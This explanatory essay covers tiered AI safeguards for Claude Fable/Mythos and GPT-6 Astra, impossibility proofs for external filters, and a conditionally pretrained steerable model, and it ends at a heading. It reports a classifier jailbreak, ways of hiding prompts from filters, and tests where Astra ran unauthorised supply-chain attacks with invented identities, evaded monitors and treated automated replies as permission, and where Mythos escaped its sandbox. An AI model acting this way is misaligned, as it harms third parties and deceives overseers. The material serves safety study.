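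Nearly every user of a public chatbot should get the same refusals, but people who defend computer networks are an exception. They need to do much of what attackers do, such as finding a flaw in a program and proving that someone could exploit it, so a model that refuses to help with this is of little use to them.

### Who gets which version

Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer, and the user is notified. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, which matters because the company set the classifiers very cautiously. At launch, they sent most questions about biology and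 chemistry to Opus.

Anthropic first released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers off and the biology and chemistry classifiers on, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the opposite settings. Because each set of classifiers can be turned on or off separately, Anthropic could make four versions from one trained model. It kept this arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as "two configurations" of the same model.

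Outside the restricted areas, the versions perform almost identically. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research, November's Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and the matching Mythos scored 75.3%.

Fable's classifiers interrupt people much more often than Anthropic's earlier classifiers for weapons questions. The earlier system flagged 0.05% of traffic, while Fable's classifiers triggered in slightly under 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's early count. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Assuming 20 requests per session, with one request triggering a classifier in 5% of sessions, Fable's classifiers would trigger on one request in 400, five times the earlier rate.

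Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard that made Fable less effective at work such as building the training systems for advanced language models. According to an extract from the original system card in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows that Anthropic replaced it within two days with a fallback to an Opus model. A hidden safeguard is harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest user who gets a poor answer cannot tell why.

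### Repairing the controller

Soon after release, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationality in real time.

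Anthropic dealt with the bypass by training a new classifier instead of a new core model. By 30 June the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. Supporters of separate controllers promise this kind of repair, and it took under three weeks. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic does not think the bypass was serious. It deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that barely passes the classifiers therefore usually gets responses only to requests in this margin. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the loss of access for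 more than two weeks gave the affected users very little protection.

The suspension also exposed a practical difficulty in matching access to the user, because a company has to know who the user is. Anthropic now has verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. It can also limit the task instead of the person. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

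Anthropic loosened the public safeguards in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8. Developers who build on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. By Anthropic's own assessment, the safeguards are as robust as before, but the core model changed at the same time.

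Anthropic built one restriction into the weights of the 5.2 model. During training, it limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, and kept the model roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas. A jailbreak cannot bring out an ability that the model never gained, but Anthropic also cannot switch that ability on for a trusted customer, as it can with the hacking skills of Mythos.

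### Astra and the refusals in its weights

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but does not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

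OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against misuse: refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and later analysis to find abuse. OpenAI put particular effort into the refusals. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained Astra so that it can make the model itself refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. A developer can therefore sometimes match access to the user without an external controller.

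OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for trusted users through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. In August it had two tiers, which Axios described in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with further training for advanced security work. When OpenAI announced Astra, it planned to give the model first to a small group of testers for advanced security work, then widen access through Daybreak Blue.

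Relaxing the external safeguards was not enough for some of this work. In November OpenAI released another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks in the RemoteExploitBench test, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. If Daybreak Blue removes the external guardrails from Astra as it did from Sol, these refusals must come from Astra's weights.

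OpenAI thus trained a second model for its most trusted customers, even though separate controllers are supposed to make a second model unnecessary. Astra's refusals were probably not the only reason, since GPT-6 Cyber also found more flaws in a test on websites (40.3% recall, compared with Astra's 32%), and OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Still, the refusals point to a trade-off. The more refusals a developer trains into the weights, the safer the model is without its controller, but the less the developer can change the model's behaviour by adjusting the controller.

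### What the classifiers hold back

Fable runs on the same weights as Mythos, so someone who gets past its classifiers reaches the model that Mythos users have, with only the model's trained refusals left as a safeguard. Anthropic warned at the June launch that models of this class could help malicious people cause serious harm in ways that other sources could not. It was particularly concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biological research.

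In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial test.

UK AISI also tests models with their safeguards disabled, which gives a better idea of how much depends on them. On 1 December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted attack route. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run that finished, while Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

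The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. No security team was watching it, one important Windows protection was off, and a routing mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. We also can't infer from the result what a member of the public could do with Astra, because the public version has its safeguards on. But the result suggests that if those safeguards failed completely, anyone with a few hundred dollars could use a very capable attacker.

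### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September, UK AISI published a test in which the harmful idea came from the model rather than from a user. The institute had given a pre-release version of Astra a security exercise inside a simulation, with the cybersecurity classifiers off. Astra also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

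In some runs, Astra then attacked software outside the exercise. It chose a program that other people maintained and wrote malicious code for it. To get the code accepted, it deceived the simulated reviewer by inventing several identities and using them to submit harmless contributions and post supportive comments. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the victims receive the malicious code through software they already trust.

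Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still did so occasionally after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

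OpenAI's test gave the opposite ranking. It used the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and measured whether the model would try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none, again without safeguards. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so Astra may have learned to avoid one kind and not the other. Another possible reason for the difference is that UK AISI's figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because UK AISI also saw a higher rate of unauthorised attack activity in general from Astra.

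Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation, which UK AISI considers the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% figure also does not measure how often the released system would carry out such an attack, because the classifiers were off during the test. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

The classifiers might not catch every attack that a model carries out during a legitimate security exercise. Those that check only the user's request are especially likely to miss one, because the request contains nothing to block. A classifier that also checks the model's output might detect malicious code, but an authorised exercise can require malicious code too. The difference is the target, so a classifier can recognise an attack only if it has information about which systems the user has permission to test. Customers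 with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards already have less of this protection.

OpenAI treats unauthorised actions as a separate problem from misuse and has built a separate controller for them. Its classifiers check Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task automatically. They cover all external use in which Astra operates software tools. The controller relies partly on that reasoning being informative, but OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In certain sabotage tasks, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded.

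A model that can run commands might also get around its controller on its own. OpenAI tested Astra for this by starting tasks just after an automatic reviewer had denied one of the model's actions, in a setting where a poor configuration let the model bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass it.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall probably comes from changes in training, since classifiers that detect misuse by users do not address this behaviour. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so it may behave worse in real use.

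UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. It identified 19 such events, two with Sol and the rest with another company's models. These models ran in configurations that ordinary customers could not buy. UK AISI is now reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on the model's own behaviour, according to IT Brief UK.

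### When someone else runs the model

A developer can apply different safeguards to different users only while it runs the model itself. If it publishes the weights, whoever runs them decides whether to use a classifier. A thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos without any classifiers. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, partly for this reason.

Even if Fable's developer keeps its weights secret, other companies publish theirs. In July 2026 UK AISI measured how far two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills. The gap was smaller than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. A skill that Fable's classifiers block today may therefore be available within months in a model that anyone can run without classifiers.

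This delay is still valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws first, and tiered access gives them the stronger version during that time. Being too strict with defenders is harmful for the same reason. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

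Distillation can shorten the delay, because a model trained on Claude's outputs gains some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic claims that its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

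## Proofs that external filters cannot always work

The UK's AI Security Institute has found a way around every company's safeguards it has tested. These tests cover only existing filters, so they don't show whether a better one would have stopped the attacks. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that some filters must fail, however well they are built. The proofs make very different assumptions, and some support much less than the papers claim.

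### What a perfect filter would have to do

A filter can make a mistake by passing forbidden text or by blocking permitted text. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is trivial, since a filter that blocks everything never passes forbidden text. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a program can avoid both. They consider a language model that could in principle write any text of any length. A perfect filter for this model exists exactly when the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine, for every text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

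The proof is that a developer could use any such algorithm as the filter, and any perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm.

A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, but not a ban on writing programs that would ever delete the user's files. Suppose we take any program that deletes nothing and add a last line that deletes the files. The new program deletes them exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect filter could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

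For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. A filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The misjudged texts can still be a tiny share of what a model writes in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum for the average error.

A perfect filter is also possible in principle if the length of the output is limited, because the forbidden outputs then form a finite list. But nobody could write that list, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible replies of 1,000 tokens.

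A simpler way to handle the file-deleting program is to have a monitor watch it run and stop it just before it deletes a file, rather than judge the program in advance. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the policy names the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action before it happens. This is a good argument for controlling an AI agent's actions directly. It doesn't help with a chemistry answer, because the harm happens after a person has read the text.

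### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter that exists in principle may still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, study filters with limited computing time in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence From Judgment*. They released the paper in July 2025 and published it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2026.

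The paper deals mainly with two kinds of filter that have no access to the model's internals. Prompt filters can block a user's prompt before it reaches the model, and output filters can block the model's reply before it reaches the user.

The results also depend on two ideas from cryptography. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. For a problem of size 100, an efficient algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while an inefficient one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to run in practice.

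The other idea is computational indistinguishability, which can be defined with a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, gives the filter either an innocent prompt or an adversarial one. The filter has to classify the prompt. The two kinds of prompt are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient filter is right noticeably more than half the time. The two kinds may still differ, but finding the difference takes too much computation.

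A filter that blocks 60% of adversarial prompts and 10% of innocent ones would win this game 75% of the time. If no filter can do much better than 50%, every filter must block both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate. A filter that blocks only 0.05% of innocent prompts would then block only about 0.05% of adversarial ones.

Unequal computing power can let a hidden message get past a filter. Cryptographers can hide a message in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a chosen number of steps to solve, and a computer has to carry out those steps one after another. A model with enough computing time can recover the message, while a filter with much less time cannot. Developers normally make filters smaller and faster than the model because filters have to run on every request, so some imbalance is almost always present.

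### What the theorems establish

The main theorem starts from any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a modified version of the model, and a source of adversarial prompts, with three properties:

- On innocent prompts, the modified model almost always behaves exactly like the original.
- On an adversarial prompt, it behaves almost exactly as the original would if it received a harmful request in plain words.
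- No filter that is much faster than the modified model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The paper extends this to other filters and stronger attackers:

| Filter | Which filters fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure |
| Prompt filter, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All efficient ones, even if stronger than the model | One-way functions exist |
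| Prompt filter, when the model has a public key | All efficient ones, even if stronger than the model | Public-key encryption is secure |
| Filter that edits prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All efficient ones whose edits leave a watermark intact | Such a watermark exists |
| Output filter | Even those with exponentially more time than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure |

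A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Nobody has proved that either exists, but it is reasonable to assume that both do, because secure communication on the internet depends on them.

The results for keys don't require the model to have more computing power than the filter, because the model has a secret that the filter lacks and extra computing time can't replace it.

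A filter that edits prompts might destroy whatever they hide. The theorem on editing uses a watermark, a pattern in a text that only someone with the right key can detect. If the watermark survives the edits, the filter has to reject the prompt or pass on a version that still works, and it can't selectively reject such prompts because it can't tell them from innocent ones. A watermark may survive a few changed words, but the theorem covers a filter that rewrites the whole prompt only if some watermark survives that too.

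The theorem on output filters relies on an unusual definition of harm. An outside judge, which represents the text's real-world effects, decides how harmful each output is, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. In the proof, this judge may need an enormous amount of computation. This is roughly like a program that does its damage only after running for many years. Ball and colleagues note that they could make the harm quicker to recognise, but the theorem would then cover only correspondingly weaker filters. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a reply that any chemist would recognise as dangerous.

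### A dilemma for the designer of a filter

Ball and colleagues argue that these results leave a developer with two bad choices. A filter weaker than the model can miss harmful requests that the model understands, while a filter as capable as the model must itself be aligned, which is the problem the developer wanted the filter to solve. A developer who had a filter that was both capable and aligned could use it in place of the untrusted model. Ball and colleagues conclude that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment".

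They apply this to the Scientist AI, a system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and estimate how probable statements are, but have no goals and take no actions. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's answer or action causes harm. The software would block the answer or action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

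Bengio and colleagues require this guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards". This avoids the problem of a filter weaker than the AI, but Ball and colleagues can then ask who guarantees that the guardrail can be trusted, and why anyone would still need the AI it guards.

On the first question, Bengio and colleagues think that the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the ability to act, so a very capable system without goals should be much easier to trust. That may be right, but it applies to their long-term plan to train the system from scratch with a new method. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model, which may carry over the problems they see in current training methods.

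A system that only estimates probabilities can't directly replace an agent that writes software. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail against this too.

The dilemma also treats capability as a single quantity, although it varies from task to task. A filter for chemical weapons has to understand chemistry about as well as the model does, but it doesn't have to write software or plan a project. Judging an answer may also be easier than producing one. A filter could therefore match the model in the subject it screens and still be too limited to replace it.

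### From the theorems to real models

The main theorem proves that every model has a modified version that a fast prompt filter can't protect. It doesn't prove that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is such a version, and Ball and colleagues concede that their models may be contrived. A company that trains its own model has no reason to build in the modification. The theorem is more relevant to someone who gets a model from a supplier they don't trust, especially in the versions of the theorem that use keys, which describe a hidden back door quite well.

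Capable models might have a similar weakness without anyone planting it, because they can follow complicated instructions that a small filter can't. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that another team, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, exploited this imbalance to get past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The cryptographic work inspired the team, but they used no cryptography themselves. This is better evidence about deployed systems than the theorem is, though it concerns particular filters, which their developers can improve.

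The formal theorem also applies only to filters that are much weaker than the model. If the model takes roughly t steps per token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps. It would not cover a filter with a hundredth of the model's computing power, which would take ten billion steps.

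The theorem is much weaker than Quanta Magazine's description of it, which says that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

The theorem on prompt filters also does not rule out a second filter on the output. The modified model answers a disguised request almost exactly as the original would answer the plain one, so an output filter can read the harmful reply. Anthropic's classifiers check both prompts and replies. The separate theorem on output filters applies only where the harm is itself very hard to recognise.

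None of the theorems covers a controller that reads the model's activations, such as Apple's adapters or the probe in Anthropic's newer system. This is probably the paper's most useful practical lesson. A model must uncover a hidden request before acting on it, so its activations should contain some trace of the request, which a probe could find without repeating the model's work. A small probe might not recognise the trace, but the proof gives no reason to think it can't.

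Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot achieve safety. Given their assumptions, they have shown this if "safety" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. They have not shown that a text filter on a particular model must fail, or how often it would.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit by attaching several simple filters to a range of current models and varying how many queries each filter could make. For every model and type of filter, the rate of harmful output fell as the number of queries allowed grew, but levelled off above zero.

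A harm rate that levels off as the filter gets more drafts is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts for some prompt are harmful, and a filter picks a safe draft whenever there is one. The chance that every draft is harmful is 35% with ten drafts and 0.5% with fifty, and it keeps falling towards zero as drafts are added. If the rate levels off instead, a likely reason is mistakes by the filter or the grader. Dutt and colleagues graded harm by looking for keywords, and a reply that warns about a danger can contain the same words as one that explains how to cause it, so some of the remaining "harmful" outputs may have been harmless.

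### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, whatever the model's architecture. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced it as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can make an AI system completely secure.

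He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His ideal AI system accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. He represents its guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof. He also shows that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer prompt that still works.

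The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
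3. This search program is short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits plus a fixed amount of code.
4. For a large enough n, the search program is therefore shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof it found, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

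The reasoning follows Gregory Chaitin's well-known version of Gödel's theorem. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a certain prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need to determine that length, only whether the policy forbids the prompt.

An example shows that these are different questions. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "anthrax". It forbids infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, yet one line of code catches all of them. The search program in step 2 even needs a way to list the forbidden prompts. So the theorem doesn't support his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

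Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. It uses the same statement about program length and has the same gap. If prompt length is limited, a complete list of forbidden prompts would also be a perfect filter in principle. He is right that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model, but that is a practical obstacle that can be shown without Gödel's work.

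His conclusion may still be true of most guardrails in use, and he offers a better reason to believe it, which is that human language is ambiguous. A request to show "how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be about history, academic cryptography or a planned attack, and a filter that sees only the request can't distinguish between them. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity in many ways. However, this argument is based on experience and doesn't prove that a successful prompt always exists.

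Ball and colleagues make by far the stronger of the two arguments. Their argument covers fewer systems and depends on unproven assumptions about cryptography, but its theorems are about what filters can and can't detect.

### Making attacks cost more than they yield

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his proof. Even if a successful prompt always exists, the proof doesn't provide a way to find it, so a developer can make the search harder. He recommends that organisations employ red teams to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, and update the guardrails whenever a red team finds one. He also recommends preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

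How quickly a developer blocks a jailbreak matters as much as how hard it is to find. Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 finding a jailbreak that earns $1,000 a day. The criminal loses $5,000 if the developer blocks it after five days, but makes $20,000 if the developer takes thirty. A separate filter has an advantage because a developer can usually replace it faster than the core model, as Anthropic did with Fable's classifier.

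Defenders are at a greater disadvantage if attackers share what they find, because only one attacker has to do the search. Vassilev warns that attackers who discover a weakness in one company's system soon try to exploit it in others that share it. Automated attacks also reduce the effort of searching.

Making attacks more expensive works best against people who want money, since they have a reason to stop when an attack is no longer profitable. A state or a well-funded group that wants a biological weapon may keep going long after that point, and it needs to succeed only once.

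## Building the control channel into the model instead

Nearly all the controllers described so far act on a core model that was not trained to work with them. A developer can instead train the model to follow a setting that can be changed each time the model runs. Behaviour stays adjustable, but the developer has to train the model first.

CTRL, whose developers chose its control codes before training, is an early example. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to hundreds of features and gave them an input separate from the text. Its main model, Mancelle, has three billion weights.

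### Keeping instructions apart from text

An ordinary language model receives its developer's instructions and a hostile user's message as one stream of tokens, and it has to infer from that stream what kind of text to write. Castillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained only on Wikipedia and Reddit. Its prediction is a sum over the two sources:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, source) · p(source | text so far)

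The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which whoever writes the text can shift. Suppose a slang word has a 10% chance of coming next on Reddit and a 0.1% chance on Wikipedia. If the model assigns a 10% probability to Reddit and 90% to Wikipedia, the word's overall probability is about 1.1%. A few chatty sentences might raise the estimate for Reddit to 90%, which would raise the word's probability to about 9%. If the operator supplies the source through a separate input, the estimate drops out of the formula, although the text still affects the other factor.

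### Training a model to read the channel

In conditional pretraining, the model receives a description of each passage while it learns to predict that passage. Castillo and colleagues prepared the descriptions and trained Mancelle like this:

1. They split educational web pages into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. They ran each segment through another model, Gemma-3-4B, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 65,536 features. After discarding unclear features and merging similar ones, they had 844 control features, each with a short description.
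3. For each segment, they listed up to 48 features that were present and up to 48 that were absent.
4. A separate network, the encoder, processed this list, and the main network read the result while predicting the segment. The main network cannot write anything back to the encoder.

The list of features describes text the model has not seen yet, so it can help the model predict that text. If C is the text so far, Y is the next segment and F is the features, the lowest prediction error the model can reach is H(Y|C) without the features and H(Y|C,F) with them. The difference is the information F adds about Y beyond what C already provides. Training teaches the model to read the channel only because this information reduces its prediction error.

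The model gains little from using the features when the preceding text already makes the next segment easy to predict. The researchers therefore swapped the continuations at 15% of segment boundaries, so a page about volcanoes might turn into one about tax law, and only the features would indicate the change. In a smaller model, this splicing increased control at full strength by 12%.

In ordinary use, nobody supplies features, so Mancelle also learned to predict the features of the next segment. It uses these predictions unless an operator replaces them.

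The researchers pretrained Mancelle on about 500 billion tokens, repeating a set of 54 billion nearly ten times. They then fine-tuned it on 1.25 million conversations. In 29% of these, GPT-4.1-mini had written the reply around a randomly chosen concept, which taught Mancelle to follow the features in conversation too.

An operator can derive the settings for a new concept from examples with and without it, or from a one-sentence description that a small network translates into features. When its features were set for loans and mortgages, Mancelle answered a question about the price of Kobe beef by discussing "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces".

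### Control and fluency

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts held out of Mancelle's training, with ten unrelated questions for each. A language model judge scored every reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the question and how fluent it was. Human raters' concept scores matched the judge's 60% of the time and each other's 54% of the time. Unsteered replies scored a little under 0.3 for the concept. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest concept score.

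| Model | Method | Concept | Addresses the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Features from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting, after fine-tuning on the steered conversations | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
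| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering vector | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Mancelle is clearly better than the steering vectors, which reached similar concept scores only by ruining the text. Its lead over prompting Qwen is within the margin of error, and Qwen's replies were much more fluent. But Qwen was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 20 times as many as Mancelle.

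Pythia achieved the highest concept score after fine-tuning on Mancelle's steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt. Strong control therefore doesn't require conditional pretraining or a separate channel. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. Even so, the case for Mancelle depends mostly on what happens when a user works against the steering.

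### Resistance to counter-steering

The researchers attacked each system by adding something to the user's request to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. In two attacks, a language model wrote the addition, and the attacker saw only the replies. The third attack required access to the weights and added optimised numbers in place of words. The table shows concept scores before and after each attack, averaged over 50 concepts.

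| System | Text found by search | Text from a trained attacker | Optimised numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, features from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned, prompting | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Qwen, prompting | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| Qwen, steering vector | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.59 |

Both kinds of text returned Qwen to roughly its unsteered level, removing nearly all the effect of prompting. Mancelle lost very little. The fine-tuned Pythia still scored higher than Mancelle after the first attack, but it lost about a third of its score to the trained attacker and two-thirds to the optimised numbers. Conditional pretraining with a separate channel seems to add resistance that fine-tuning alone does not provide.

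However, all these attacks targeted Mancelle at full strength, where the operator's features replace the model's predictions and the user's text cannot change them. At half strength, the concept score was only 0.37, so useful control needs a setting close to the maximum. The channel also protects only the features an operator has set. Without steering, the model predicts the features from the text, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate those predictions.

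A built-in control channel also gives little protection against someone who can change the model's activations. Subtracting the concept's direction from the activations removed up to 39% of Mancelle's concept score while the text kept at least 80% of its fluency. The same attack removed 11% of the score when Qwen was controlled by prompting and 65% when it was controlled by a steering vector. When the attacker could also insert the optimised numbers directly into 14 of Mancelle's layers, its score fell from 1.33 to 0.38.

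The concepts were topics such as rental services and ecology, and the paper does not test whether Mancelle can refuse dangerous requests. Safety usually requires steering away from something, and here the results were mixed. Reversing the features for a concept suppressed it with less loss of fluency than the other methods. But written descriptions of what to avoid made the concept more prominent, apparently because the network that translates descriptions responded to the topic but not the negation.

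The channel may also reduce Mancelle's general ability. Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia without steering data. Castillo and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated training data, but their smaller experiment suggests that the channel itself may be the cause. A Mancelle with 400 million weights scored 20.8% on MMLU and solved 1.2% of a set of programming problems. Two ordinary models, trained on the same source data for the same number of steps, scored 29% to 30% and solved about 11%. One of them differed from the small Mancelle only in lacking the channel.

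### A safety bit inside the computation

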